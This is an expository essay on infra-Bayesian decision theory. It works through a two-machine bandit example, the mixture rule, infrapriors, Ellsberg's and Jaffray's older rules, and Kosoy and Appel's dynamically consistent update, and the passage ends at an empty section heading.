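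If the agent added the disaster environment to Open instead of keeping it separate, every policy would have a guaranteed value of 0 under Open, so Open would no longer affect the choice of policy. The agent would then choose based on Promising alone. It would still play R, but it would have no reason to go back to S if R turned out to be bad. In general, a hypothesis that allows ruin whatever the agent does can't help it choose between policies.

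The meteor example assumes that nothing the agent does matters if the meteor is coming. The reader objected that some actions, such as saying tearful goodbyes, might still matter a little, and that a maximin agent would then spend a lot of its time on them. Appel agreed that this would happen if the agent had complete Knightian uncertainty about the meteor. The result is different if the agent has ordinary probabilities over two hypotheses, only one of which allows for the meteor.

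Suppose the agent gives doom a probability of 0.05 and normal life 0.95. Under doom, farewells are worth 0.02 and everything else is worth 0. Under normal life, playing the machines is worth 0.6 and farewells are worth 0.5. The values are

playing: 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.570

farewells: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.476

so the agent plays. A plain maximin agent with both possibilities in one set compares only the worst cases, which are 0 for playing and 0.02 for farewells. It says its farewells, and would do so however unlikely it was that the meteor would come. The infra-Bayesian agent would switch to farewells only if the probability of doom were above 83%.

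The possibility of doom can still affect the agent's behaviour in small ways. Appel's example was calling your parents, which leaves you only slightly worse off if life goes on as normal. Suppose playing with a break for a phone call is worth 0.599 under normal life and 0.02 under doom. Its value is then 0.57005, slightly more than playing without a break, so the agent makes the call.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.05 can change the comparison between two policies by at most 0.05. In the farewell example, playing has a weighted advantage of 0.095 in normal life, so no hypothesis with a probability of 0.05 could reverse the comparison, whatever disasters it contained.

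Without such limits on the rewards, a small probability of an enormous loss can still dominate if the agent could do something to prevent it. Another reader imagined a hostile superintelligence that needs energy to do harm. An agent that plans for the worst might then burn all the energy it can find, to keep it from being used. Appel worked through this case with two hypotheses, one in which the world is normal and one in which the possible harm grows with the energy available. The agent acts normally if

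(probability that the world is normal) × (what burning the energy would cost there)

is greater than

(probability of the hostile world) × (what burning the energy would save there).

Ordinary Bayesian agents face the same kind of trade-off when they decide whether to insure against a disaster. Appel thought the agent would probably choose a policy that acts normally at first and burns energy only if things start to go badly.

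### Kosoy's reply on worst-case reasoning

Another reader asked Kosoy to defend worst-case reasoning itself. Worst cases can be arbitrarily different from average ones, so a guarantee about them may be reassuring, but choosing policies based on them seemed suspicious to the reader. For example, a person might die of a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody plans their day around that worst case.

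Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesianism doesn't consider the worst case in this sense, because the agent has a prior over many hypotheses and uses the maximin rule only within each one. One hypothesis might put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds. The agent would learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly. If the limit is one in a million, even the worst environment under that hypothesis leaves the agent almost certain to survive, and ordinary plans keep nearly all their value. The reply depends on the prior containing such a hypothesis. An agent whose only hypothesis is that anything could happen can't learn such a limit.

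The value a hypothesis guarantees is a lower bound only if the hypothesis is true. The reader is therefore right that, even if an agent in a complicated world has no average case, it doesn't have the real worst case either when the truth may lie outside all of its hypotheses. But the agent can protect itself by giving some probability to a very broad hypothesis. Suppose R pays 0.9 for ten rounds and then nothing, so that Promising is false but Open is still true. The testing policy leaves R after the eleventh round and earns 53.5 over 100 rounds. The policy of trying R once and then keeping the better machine, which was best for the Bayesian agent with its two precise environments, would earn only 9.

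Kosoy's own argument against relying on an average case concerns the dogmatic belief in a low-complexity world that she attributes to Bayesian agents. People often justify Solomonoff induction by saying that we live in a simple universe. An actual agent would have to use a limited version whose hypotheses are all easy to compute. Justifying that version would require assuming that the universe is both simple and easy to compute, which Kosoy says is false. A limited infra-Bayesian version needs only the weaker assumption that the universe has some simple and easily computed properties that the agent can exploit.

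Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism assumes the worst only of what is "not only unknown but unknowable". She compared this informally to logic, where a theory is a list of statements and a model is any possible world in which they are all true. The agent assumes the worst model of its theory, so it makes every gain that it can prove it will make. If the theory is that R yields at least 0.8 every round, the agent can prove that 100 plays will yield at least 80, but not that they will yield 81, because R yields exactly 0.8 every time in one model of the theory.

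## Why the rule is still maximin, and what the division into hypotheses changes

The mixture is exactly the maximin rule applied to a single set of environments that the agent builds from its hypotheses and its prior, though it also looks like a compromise between Bayesian averaging and worst-case choice. An infra-Bayesian agent that tests machine R is therefore still a worst-case agent. It explores because its set leaves out some of the environments that would have discouraged it from testing R.

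### Many sets or one

Kosoy described this equivalence in the AXRP interview. Each choice of one environment per hypothesis gives an average of the chosen environments, weighted by the prior. These averages form one convex set, and maximizing the guaranteed value over that set is the same as maximizing the mixture.

To average environments is to hold a lottery before the first round. The lottery picks environment e₁ with probability ζ₁, e₂ with probability ζ₂ and so on, and the whole game then takes place in the environment it picked. The agent doesn't see the result. Write v(π, e) for the expected total reward of policy π in environment e. In the averaged environment, the policy's expected total is

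ζ₁ × v(π, e₁) + ζ₂ × v(π, e₂) + …

Nature wants to make this sum as low as possible and may choose e₁ from H₁, e₂ from H₂ and so on. Each choice affects only one term, and no choice restricts another. The lowest sum is therefore the sum of the lowest terms:

ζ₁ × (guaranteed value of π under H₁) + ζ₂ × (guaranteed value of π under H₂) + …

This is the mixture. The merged set is also convex. Suppose one average uses e₁ and e₂, and another uses f₁ and f₂. A half-and-half mix of the two averages then uses a half-and-half mix of e₁ and f₁ and a half-and-half mix of e₂ and f₂. The first is in H₁ and the second is in H₂, because both sets are convex. Kosoy and Appel proved the same result for infinite lists of hypotheses and for objects more general than credal sets.

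In the two-machine game with a probability of 0.1 on Promising, each member of the merged set is a lottery with a 10% chance of an environment from Promising and a 90% chance of one from Open. The worst member for the testing policy has a 10% chance that R pays 0.8 every round and a 90% chance that R always pays 0. Over 100 rounds the testing policy earns

0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 49.5 = 52.55

there, the same value that the mixture gave it.

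The environment where R is certain to pay 0 forever is not in the merged set, because every member has at least a 10% chance that R never pays below 0.8. A plain maximin agent with Open as its set stays with S because of that one environment. The same agent would test R if it started from the merged set, since a plain maximin agent explores whenever every environment in its set gives R a large enough chance of being good. So an objection to the maximin rule itself also applies to infra-Bayesian agents. The prior helps only against the objection that the agent plans for the wrong set of environments.

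### What nature may not change

Nature picks the environments, but the prior fixes the odds of the lottery. If nature could also set the odds, it would put all the weight on the hypothesis with the lowest guaranteed value, because an average can never be lower than its smallest term. The value of a policy would then be

the lowest of its guaranteed values under H₁, H₂, …

and the prior would have no effect. The corresponding set contains every mixture of members of any of the hypotheses, in any proportions. For Promising and Open this set is simply Open, so the agent never tries R.

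Kosoy allows a set of priors, called an infraprior, in place of a single prior, which covers the range between fixed and free odds. If the set contains one prior, the agent follows the mixture rule, and if it contains every possible prior, the agent considers only the lowest guaranteed value. In the two-machine game, the worst prior for the testing policy gives Promising the smallest probability. If the priors in the agent's set give Promising probabilities from 0.01 to 0.9, the agent never tests R over 100 rounds, because 0.01 is below the threshold of 0.016. This happens even though most of the priors in the set strongly favour a test.

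Kosoy also applies infrapriors to infra-regret. With a single prior, it makes no difference whether the agent maximizes the mixture or minimizes its average infra-regret, because the mixture's value and the average infra-regret always add up to the average of the best guaranteed values. With an infraprior, that total depends on which prior nature uses, so the two rules can disagree. Under completely free odds, an agent that maximizes its guaranteed value stays with S. The worst infra-regret is 30 for playing S throughout and 0.5 for the testing policy, so an agent that minimizes it will almost always test R. This rule applies Savage's remedy to hypotheses instead of single environments.

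### The same two cases, together and apart

Now let R pay the same amount in every round, either 0 or 0.9, so that a single play reveals which. We can describe this with a single hypothesis that contains both cases. Because hypotheses are convex, it also contains every lottery between them. Playing S throughout guarantees 50 over 100 rounds. Trying R once and keeping the better machine guarantees only 49.5, because R might pay 0. The agent therefore stays with S.

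The agent's infra-regret, the theory's measure of lost reward, is zero because no policy can guarantee more than 50 when R might give no reward. But if R does give 0.9, the agent gets 50 when it could have had 90, and playing R once would have been enough to learn its reward.

If the two cases are separate hypotheses, and "R pays 0.9" has a probability of 0.1, then trying R once is worth

0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 49.5 = 53.55

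against 50 for S, and the agent tests R. It considers the same two cases as before. The only new thing is that it has committed itself to a probability for each.

The agent can turn several hypotheses into one in two ways. It can average them with the prior, as in the equivalence above, which keeps the odds and leaves the value of every policy unchanged. Or it can pool them by putting all their environments into one set and discarding the odds, which changes what the agent does.

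Pooling never raises the value of any policy. If a policy has a guaranteed value of m₁ under one hypothesis and a lower one, m₂, under another, pooling the two reduces the policy's value by

(probability of the first hypothesis) × (m₁ − m₂).

Pooling the two cases doesn't change the value of playing S, which earns 50 in both. It lowers the value of trying R by 0.1 × (90 − 49.5) = 4.05, from 53.55 to 49.5. A policy that explores in order to exploit what it finds will usually do much better in some cases than in others, so pooling them tends to lower its value substantially.

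How much the agent loses depends on which cases it pools. Suppose R gives the same reward every round, which is 0 with probability 0.9, 0.6 with probability 0.05, or 0.9 with probability 0.05. A hypothesis that pools several cases gets their combined probability. Playing S is worth 50 however the cases are grouped.

| Grouping of the three cases | Value of trying R once and keeping the better machine | Choice |
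|---|---|---|
| Three separate hypotheses | 52.05 | Try R |
| 0 and 0.6 pooled | 51.525 | Try R |
| 0.6 and 0.9 pooled | 50.55 | Try R |
| 0 and 0.9 pooled | 50.025 | Try R |
| All three pooled | 49.5 | Play S |

The agent loses more here by pooling the two good cases than by pooling the middling case with the bad one. It still has a reason to test R as long as at least one hypothesis guarantees that R beats S, but when 0 and 0.9 are pooled, that reason is so weak that the test would not be worthwhile in a game of fewer than 95 rounds.

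Kosoy has pointed out that a policy's value under the mixture doesn't depend on how the prior is split into hypotheses, but its regret does. In the example with two cases, averaging produces a set with one member, a lottery with a 10% chance that R pays 0.9. S has an infra-regret of 3.55 if this prior is treated as a single hypothesis, but if it is treated as two, S has an infra-regret of 40 under one and 0 under the other. The choice between S and the test is the same either way. The value is only guaranteed to stay the same for splits that average back to the same merged set, so pooling can still change it.

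### Unknown and unknowable

Kosoy's claim that infra-Bayesianism assumes the worst only of the unknowable does not hold for the pooled hypothesis. The agent could learn R's payment in one round, losing at most 0.5, but it still assumes the worst about that payment.

The claim can also fail in the opposite direction. In a single-round game, the agent has to choose before it can learn anything about R. If "R pays 0.9" and "R pays 0" are separate hypotheses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, R is worth 0.54 and S is worth 0.5, so the agent plays R instead of assuming the worst about it.

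The agent assumes the worst about exactly those things to which it hasn't assigned a probability. Whoever designs the prior can try to assign probabilities to what the agent can learn and leave the rest without them, and Kosoy's claim is good advice for doing so. But the claim doesn't follow from the mixture rule, which works the same way whether the division is sensible or foolish.

Kosoy's comparison with logic fares better. If an agent's theory is that R pays either 0 every round or 0.9 every round, it can prove that playing S will earn 50, but not that trying R will earn more than 49.5. An agent that takes every gain it can prove will therefore stay with S, which is also the maximin choice under the pooled hypothesis. So the comparison describes how an agent chooses within any hypothesis, including one that groups environments badly.

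### Why weigh the hypotheses and not their contents?

A reader who discussed the definition of regret with Kosoy counted three layers in it: probabilities over hypotheses, Knightian uncertainty over the environments in each hypothesis, and probabilities within each environment. The reader understood the need for the inner two layers, but found it strange to treat the choice of hypothesis as random and then judge the policy by the worst case under whichever hypothesis came up.

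One could object that an agent giving Promising a probability of 0.1 must have some basis for the number. It should be able to use the same sort of basis to infer something about the environments in Open, for instance that a machine that never pays is only one of a great many possibilities. If it can weigh these possibilities, it should, and it becomes a Bayesian. If it has no basis for weighing them, perhaps it has none for the 0.1 either. It should then drop the prior and consider only the lowest guaranteed value, so it would go back to playing S for ever.

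Part of Kosoy's answer was that the theory doesn't depend on the outer layer. Average regret and worst-case regret are both standard in reinforcement learning theory, and Kosoy's own papers prove bounds that hold under every hypothesis in a class, without a prior over the hypotheses. This answer is enough for those theorems, but not for an agent that chooses its policy by the mixture rule, which needs the weights.

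Kosoy's main justification was that the weights come from a prior that favours simple descriptions, each of which the agent replaces with a coarser one. This reply goes further than it may seem to. Each detailed description belongs to the coarse hypothesis that replaces it, so a policy's guaranteed value under the hypothesis can't be higher than its expected reward under the description. Averaging over the prior then gives

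value of π in the mixture ≤ expected reward of π under the original, detailed prior.

So if the probabilities of Promising and Open came about in this way, a Bayesian with unlimited computing power and the original prior would expect the testing policy to earn at least 52.55. The infra-Bayesian agent can't calculate that expectation, but it can calculate this lower limit, and it picks the policy with the highest limit. This answers the dilemma well. The agent has a basis for weighting the hypotheses, and it takes the minimum within each one because it can't do the calculations needed to weigh the environments inside.

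The answer also counts against the pooled hypothesis. "R pays 0.9 every round" is very easy to compute with, so the agent had no need to make it coarser. Pooling it with "R pays 0 every round" still gives a valid lower limit for each policy, but the limit for trying R is 49.5, while the true expectation is 53.55. The agent picks the wrong policy because this limit is much looser than the limits for some other policies.

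The reply leaves two gaps. It relies on the simplicity prior, so it won't persuade anyone who has Knightian doubts about that prior too. It also requires someone to sort the detailed descriptions into hypotheses. Counting a description towards Promising requires knowing that its payments never fall below 0.8, and for a complicated description this may be as hard to establish as computing the payments themselves. If the sorter assigns every doubtful description to Open to be safe, Promising gets less probability than it should, and the agent has less reason to explore.

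In Kosoy's other justification, the weights are tolerances for infra-regret, and more complicated hypotheses get looser ones. Kosoy added that one can usually guarantee the same limit on regret for every hypothesis only if their complexity is capped. Otherwise, the limit has to loosen as complexity grows, and a prior is a convenient way to arrange this.

On this reading, it makes sense to set standards for hypotheses rather than for each environment inside them, because the standards for single environments may be impossible to meet. Open contains an environment for every possible list of payments, including every list on which R pays either 0 or 1 in each round. If 100 tosses of a fair coin produce such a list, past payments carry no information about the next one, so the agent averages 0.5 a round whatever it does. A player who knew the list would choose R whenever it was about to pay 1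 and S otherwise, and would average 0.75. The average gap is 25 points over the 100 rounds, so every policy falls at least that far short of the best one on some list. The agent can still hope to do nearly as well as a player who knows only that Open is true.

The case of the two constant machines is different, because an agent that tries R once and keeps the better machine falls short by at most 0.5 whichever case it is in. The agent can easily meet a separate standard for each case, so the two cases should be separate hypotheses. Both justifications support this, although one is based on what the agent can compute and the other on what it can learn.

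The tolerance reading offers much less guidance on how large the weights should be. Suppose Promising has a weight of 0.01. Over 100 rounds the average infra-regret is 0.3 for playing S and 0.495 for the testing policy, so the agent never tries R. If R is good, the agent gives up a guaranteed 30 points. A designer who finds that unacceptable can raise the weight to 0.02, and the agent will test R. If the weights are only tolerances, this change reflects the designer's decision about how much the agent should be prepared to risk in order to explore, and no evidence about R could show that 0.02 is right and 0.01 is wrong.

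### Older rules of the same form

Decision theorists were using rules that average a prior with a minimum long before infra-Bayesianism, and they had a version of the same argument about them. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, considered people who have a best estimate of the probabilities but don't fully trust it. They also have a set of other distributions that still seem reasonable. Ellsberg proposed that such a person scores each option by

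ρ × (expected payoff under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected payoff in the set),

where ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate. Ellsberg based the rule on work by the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann from 1952.

Ellsberg's example is an urn in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are yellow or black in an unknown proportion. Suppose a win is worth 6, ρ is one quarter, and the best estimate is that the three colours are equally common. A bet on red then scores 2 and a bet on yellow scores 0.5. If both bets also pay out on black, the red bet scores 2.5 and the yellow bet scores 4, so the preference reverses. Most of the people Ellsberg asked chose this way, which violates Savage's sure-thing principle that a choice between two options should not depend on a result they share.

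Ellsberg's rule is the mixture rule with two hypotheses. One contains only the best estimate and has probability ρ. The other contains all the reasonable distributions and has probability 1 − ρ. As with Promising and Open, the first lies inside the second. Merging them gives a single set in which the share of yellow balls runs from 1/12 to 7/12, instead of from 0 to 2/3. A person who applies the maximin rule to this narrower range scores all four bets as before, so nobody could tell from the choices alone whether a person has a wide range of doubt and some confidence in an estimate, or a narrower range and no estimate.

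Ellsberg also imagined a follower of Savage objecting that the estimate already takes the bad possibilities into account, so giving extra weight to the worst of them counts them twice. In the reply he imagined, the estimate rests on very little, so when the stakes are high it is reasonable to prefer an option whose expected payoff doesn't depend much on which of the reasonable distributions is true, provided it gives up little expected payoff under the estimate. The person giving this reply could weigh all the possibilities but doesn't trust the result, whereas Kosoy's agent can't weigh them all.

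In robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when a model is slightly wrong, a similar set goes by the name of ε-contamination. It contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε) × P + ε × Q,

where P is the model and Q can be any distribution at all. The worst case over this set is the mixture of two hypotheses, one that contains only P and one that contains everything. Appel's meteor example has this form, with the normal game as P and an ε of 0.05. There the second hypothesis cancelled out, because it allowed a disaster that was equally bad under every policy.

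The closest parallel is in the theory of belief functions, which assign probabilities to sets of possibilities instead of single ones. *Linear utility theory for belief functions* (Jaffray, 1989) extended expected utility theory to these functions. *Decision Making with Belief Functions* (Jaffray and Wakker, 1994) illustrates the approach with a shopkeeper deciding at closing time whether to serve one last customer or leave for a concert. He knows that 60% of customers own a low-priced television, 30% a medium-priced one and 10% a high-priced one. He also knows that people replace their television with one from the same price range or the next one up, but not how often they do either. So for the customer's purchase, he can assign a probability of 60% to "low or medium", 30% to "medium or high" and 10% to "high" alone.

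Say that the three kinds of sale are worth 1, 2 and 4 to the shopkeeper. If he assumes the worst within each group of customers, serving the customer is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6.

If the shopkeeper assumes the best, it is worth 2.8. Jaffray's rule allows any weighting of the worst and best results in each group. *Linear utility theory for belief functions* says the formula can therefore represent optimists as well as pessimists. With all the weight on the worst result, it is the mixture rule for a single decision in which each hypothesis gives a set of possible outcomes and no information about which will occur. The equivalence with a single set holds here too. The shopkeeper's information is consistent with many probability distributions over the three kinds of sale, and the lowest expected profit among them is again 1.6. If he ignored the percentages and considered only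 the worst possible sale, he would put the value at 1.

Infra-Bayesianism extends this by allowing any credal sets as hypotheses, including ones with probabilities of their own, and by using policies for a long series of decisions as its options. Jaffray and Wakker put the probabilities first and the ignorance second. They contrast this with classical statistics, which starts with ignorance about a parameter and then gives the probability of each result given that parameter. Combining the two arrangements produces the three layers that puzzled Kosoy's reader.

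Jaffray and Wakker also answer the dilemma, without appealing to limited computing power. They keep Savage's sure-thing principle for events that have definite probabilities, such as which kind of television the customer owns, and give it up for the rest. They assume that a person's preferences are consistent and continuous, and depend only on the probability that each option gives to each set of outcomes. Under these assumptions, they prove that a person obeys the restricted principle exactly when they rank options by a weighted average over sets. It is therefore coherent to weigh some things and not others. They cite experiments by Cohen and Jaffray from 1988 which suggest that people do follow the principle for events with clear probabilities.

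The theorem doesn't require pessimism. If the person also never ranks an option below one that is no better in any case, the value of a set depends only on its worst and best outcomes, but the person chooses how to weigh the two, and considering only the worst is one such choice.

The theorem also doesn't determine which uncertainties should get probabilities. The shopkeeper has percentages for the old televisions and none for the new ones, so the division is already given. Jaffray and Wakker say that in other cases the division isn't obvious and "requires creativity on the part of the decision maker". They add that the best division may differ from one option to another, which is awkward for an agent that has to fix its hypotheses before it compares any policies.

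## How evidence changes what the agent does

The mixture rule compares whole policies before the first round, so an infra-Bayesian agent could choose a policy at the start and follow it to the end without revising its beliefs. But few agents could plan for every possible run of payments in advance, so an agent needs a way to use what it has seen to decide what to do next. It can't do this by using Bayes' rule to find out which hypothesis is true, because its hypotheses are sets of environments.

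### Why Bayes' rule does not apply

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose machine R pays 0.8 in the first round. In some environments in Promising, R was certain to pay 0.8, and in others it was certain to pay 0.9. The likelihood under Promising could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and so could the likelihood under Open. If Promising had a prior probability of 0.1, Bayes' rule could now give it any probability, depending on which environment is chosen to represent each set.

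The hypotheses also overlap, so evidence for one need not be evidence against another. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy described an agent that watches a sequence of bits and has one hypothesis each about the even bits, the odd bits, all the bits, and how each bit relates to the next. If the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, then "every odd bit is 1", "every even bit is 0" and "each bit differs from the next" are all true.

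Every environment in Promising is also in Open, so any observation that rules out Open also rules out Promising. If good payments from R change what the agent does, they don't do so by ruling out Open.

### Updating each environment separately

An obvious alternative is to apply Bayes' rule to each member of the set separately and drop any member that gave the observation zero probability. Statisticians call this the generalized Bayes rule.

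This rule ignores how well each member predicted the observation. In Kosoy and Appel's example, a set has two distributions, and one gave the observation a probability of 0.5 while the other gave it 0.01. Both stay in the set, and the agent is as undecided between them as before. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that an agent using the generalized Bayes rule can't learn anything without prior information, however strong the data. For example, an agent that knows nothing about a coin might allow every probability distribution over its bias. One of these assigns probability 1 to a 0.1 chance of heads, and updating on 1,000 heads in a row doesn't change that. So the agent still can't exclude a 0.1 chance of heads on the next toss.

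Updating each member separately can also make the agent abandon a good plan. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with a game in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". One hypothesis contains two environments, Copy and Reverse. In Copy, the agent gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads". (A reader raised this last value from 0 to sharpen the conflict.) Suppose the agent can't randomize its answers.

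If the agent always says "tails", it expects 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse. If it names the side that came up, it expects 1 in Copy but only 0.3 in Reverse. The agent plans to always say "tails" because that guarantees 0.5, while naming the side guarantees only 0.3. If the coin then comes up heads, updating each environment separately leaves both in the set, because each gave heads a probability of one half. Saying "heads" now guarantees 0.1 and saying "tails" guarantees 0, so the agent abandons its plan and says "heads". An agent that updates this way ends up naming the side that came up, so its guarantee before the toss is 0.3 instead of 0.5.

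Kosoy explained the problem on AXRP as a loss of hedging. The best plan hedges across everything that might happen, so that the agent doesn't do too badly in any environment. In this game, saying "tails" after tails already earns the agent a lot in Copy, so the plan uses the heads branch to protect it in Reverse. An agent that forgets the tails branch once it sees heads no longer knows that it already does well enough in Copy.

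The two-machine game has the same problem. Suppose Promising starts with a probability of 0.1 and R pays 0.8 every round. The agent updates each environment separately but does not change the probabilities of the two hypotheses, since both sets contain environments in which these payments were certain. In every round, it then faces a shorter version of the original game. With n rounds left, testing R is worthwhile only if the probability of Promising is above 5/(3n + 5), and this threshold rises above 0.1 when fewer than 15 rounds remain. So after 86 good payments in a row, the agent goes back to S for the last 14 rounds. It loses 4.2 points that were guaranteed under Promising. It gains no protection under Open, because the worst case for its policy there was a payment of 0 in the first round.

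### The infra-Bayesian update

In Kosoy and Appel's update, the agent keeps two numbers it would otherwise lose for each environment. The first, λ, is the probability the environment assigned to what the agent has observed. The agent multiplies the environment's predictions about the future by λ and doesn't rescale them to add up to one. The second is a constant, b, which is the reward the environment would have produced in all the cases where the agent observed something else, weighted by the probability of each case and assuming the agent followed its plan.

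A continuation is a plan for what to do from now on. The agent gives it the score

lowest value, over all environments in the hypothesis, of λ × (expected total reward under the continuation) + b.

The total includes any reward the agent has already received. If there are several hypotheses, the agent averages their scores using the original prior, just as it averaged guaranteed values before the game. Kosoy and Appel use the term a-measure for scaled predictions paired with a constant. After an update, a credal set usually becomes a set of a-measures that can't be turned back into a plain credal set, so their theory needs more general objects.

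The agent needs both numbers. Suppose the set contains the two distributions from before, a good predictor that gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and a bad predictor that gave it 0.01. Action X is worth 1 under the good predictor and 0 under the bad one, while action Y is worth 0.2 under the good predictor and 0.5 under the bad one. If the agent had observed something else, it would have earned 0.6 under either predictor. Then b is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the good predictor and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 for the bad one.

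| How the agent updates | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each distribution separately | 0 | 0.2 | Y |
| Scaling by λ only | 0 | 0.005 | Y |
| Scaling by λ and adding b | 0.594 | 0.4 | X |

Scaling alone makes matters worse because it shrinks the rewards under the worst-predicting distribution almost to nothing. That distribution then becomes the worst case for nearly every action, so it controls the choice. Adding the constant corrects this. The distribution gave most of its probability to the agent being somewhere else and earning 0.6, so under it the agent's present action makes almost no difference to the total.

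The update can't conflict with the original plan, because λ × (expected total under the continuation) + b is the whole policy's expected total reward in that environment. The first term depends on what the agent does now, and b doesn't. A continuation's score is therefore the value that the whole policy guaranteed before the game began. In the coin game, b is 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse. After heads, saying "heads" scores 0.3 and saying "tails" scores 0.5, the same values that the two original plans guaranteed. This property, called dynamic consistency, means that if the agent preferred at the start to take some action after a given observation, it still prefers that action when the observation arrives.

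Kosoy has since pointed out that an equivalent rule appeared in a 1993 paper by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who described beliefs as rankings of actions instead of sets of pairs.

The reader who changed the coin game didn't see why the agent should follow its earlier plan. Once the coin has come up heads, the agent can no longer get the rewards for tails, and saying "heads" has the better worst case. Kosoy replied that the same question applies to Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective and nothing forces today's beliefs to follow from yesterday's. But someone designing a learning algorithm judges it by how well it does from the start, and so has good reason to want it to keep to its plan. Kosoy accepted that an agent might sometimes trust its later reasoning more than its earlier reasoning, and would then need a different way to revise its beliefs.

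I find the reply convincing for the two machines, where the agent that returned to S after 86 good payments lost 4.2 points under one hypothesis and gained nothing under the other. The coin game is harder to judge, because the agent that keeps to its plan risks getting 0 when it could have made sure of 0.1.

Dynamic consistency also makes updating harder. To find b, the agent has to know what it would have done in situations that never arose, and how well it would have fared. This may take as much work as planning the whole policy in advance. Another reader doubted that the requirement was worth the effort for agents with limited computing power, and noted that people don't meet it. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already satisfies, but expected practical algorithms to use simpler updates, and suspected that in some kinds of environment an agent could forget everything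 except its current state and lose very little.

### The two machines after the first payment

In the two-machine game, b is easy to find. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, Promising has a probability of 0.1, and the agent begins with the testing policy, which plays R until R pays less than 0.8 and then plays S.

Suppose R pays 0.8 in the first round. An environment in Open that gave this payment a probability of λ gave a probability of 1 − λ to other payments. The worst of these for the agent was 0, after which it would have played S and finished with 49.5. If a continuation guarantees g over the remaining 99 rounds, its score under Open is the lowest value of

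λ × (0.8 + g) + (1 − λ) × 49.5

for any λ from 0 to 1. This is either 0.8 + g or 49.5, whichever is smaller. A continuation therefore lowers the score under Open only if it guarantees less than 48.7. Playing R until it disappoints guarantees 49, because the worst that can happen is a payment of 0 in the next round followed by 98 rounds of S. Playing S guarantees 49.5. Both are above 48.7, so both score 49.5 under Open, and Promising decides between them.

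| Continuation after a first payment of 0.8 | Score under Promising | Score under Open | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| S for the remaining 99 rounds | 50.3 | 49.5 | 49.58 |
| R until it pays below 0.8, then S | 80 | 49.5 | 52.55 |
| R for the remaining 99 rounds | 80 | 0.8 | 8.72 |

Open still rules out the policy of playing R regardless of its rewards, because that policy guarantees nothing over the remaining rounds. But Open no longer gives the agent a reason to prefer S to another careful test.

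Now suppose the first payment is 0. No environment in Promising allowed this, so λ is 0 for all of them, and only the constant is left. Every continuation scores 80 under Promising, the value the agent would have expected if R had paid well. Promising still adds 8 points to every option in the mixture, so it doesn't affect the choice. Under Open, playing S scores 49.5 and testing R once more scores 49, so the agent plays S.

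The agent has learned something in both cases. Its prior is still 0.1 and 0.9, but the evidence has changed which hypotheses give different scores to the options it now has. After a good payment, S and a further test score the same under Open, and after a bad payment, all options score the same under Promising.

One can also write the update so that the weights of the hypotheses do change. Kosoy and Appel prove a counterpart of Bayes' theorem in which another quantity replaces the likelihood. With rewards scaled so that the best possible total is 1 and the worst is 0, it is

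(score if the total after this observation were 1) − (score if it were 0).

For a hypothesis with a single environment, this quantity is (λ + b) − b, the ordinary likelihood, so Bayes' rule is a special case. After a first payment of 0.8, it is about 0.8 for Promising and 0.495 for Open, which raises the weight of Promising from 10% to about 15%. The scores within each hypothesis are rescaled to match, so the agent's choice is the same as before.

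The 15% weight measures how much the agent's future rewards matter under Promising compared with Open, not the probability that Promising is true. A Bayesian who began with a probability of 0.1 that R always gives a reward of 0.8 and 0.9 that R always gives a reward of 0 would now be certain that R is good. The infra-Bayesian agent is far from certain, but it also keeps playing R.

Each further good payment reduces what the agent must still guarantee to keep its score under Open from falling. After ten payments of 0.8, the agent has 8 points, so a continuation lowers that score only if it guarantees less than 41.5. Another careful test guarantees 44.5, so it doesn't lower the score. After 62 such payments, the agent has 49.6 points, and nothing it does from then on can lower its score under Open, however much it wastes.

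### Why nature gains nothing by imitating Promising

Since Open contains every environment in Promising, nature can behave exactly as Promising predicts for any length of time and then stop giving rewards. This seems a serious problem for an agent that keeps playing R because R has given good rewards, since no number of good rewards can show that the next one will be good.

But to imitate Promising, nature has to pay the agent at least 0.8 a round. If R pays 0.8 for k rounds and then 0, the testing policy ends with a total of

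0.8k + 0.5 × (99 − k) = 49.5 + 0.3k.

The agent gets 49.5 if nature never imitates Promising, 52.5 if nature imitates it for ten rounds, and 64.5 if nature imitates it for fifty. The agent never has to decide whether it is in Promising or an imitation, because it would do the same thing in either.

This argument depends on the evidence being the reward itself. Suppose a lamp on machine R shows green or red, and the agent then makes a single choice between R and S. Under one hypothesis, with probability 0.4, the lamp is always green and R pays 0.9. Under the other, the lamp and R's payment could be anything, so in the worst case the lamp is green and R pays 0. The policy of playing R on green and S on red is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.36, which is less than the 0.5 from playing S, so the agent plays S even when the lamp is green.

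The lamp becomes useful if the broad hypothesis is more specific about it. Suppose that hypothesis says the lamp is green half the time, whatever R pays. Nature can no longer choose the colour, so the same policy is worth

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.51,

and the agent plays R when the lamp is green. Every environment in the broad hypothesis now has the same λ of one half, so the lamp counts as evidence in the ordinary Bayesian way.

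Nature can also gain from imitation if the damage it can do later is large compared with what it must give the agent first. Suppose that under Open, R can take up to 40 points from the agent in the last round. Nature could then give the agent 0.8 points a round for 99 rounds and take 40 in the hundredth, leaving an agent that still played R with 39.2. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore plans to play R for up to 99 rounds and switch to S for the last one. Switching gives up 0.3 points under Promising and keeps the agent's guarantee under Open at 49.5.

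### Betting on bits that may be unpredictable

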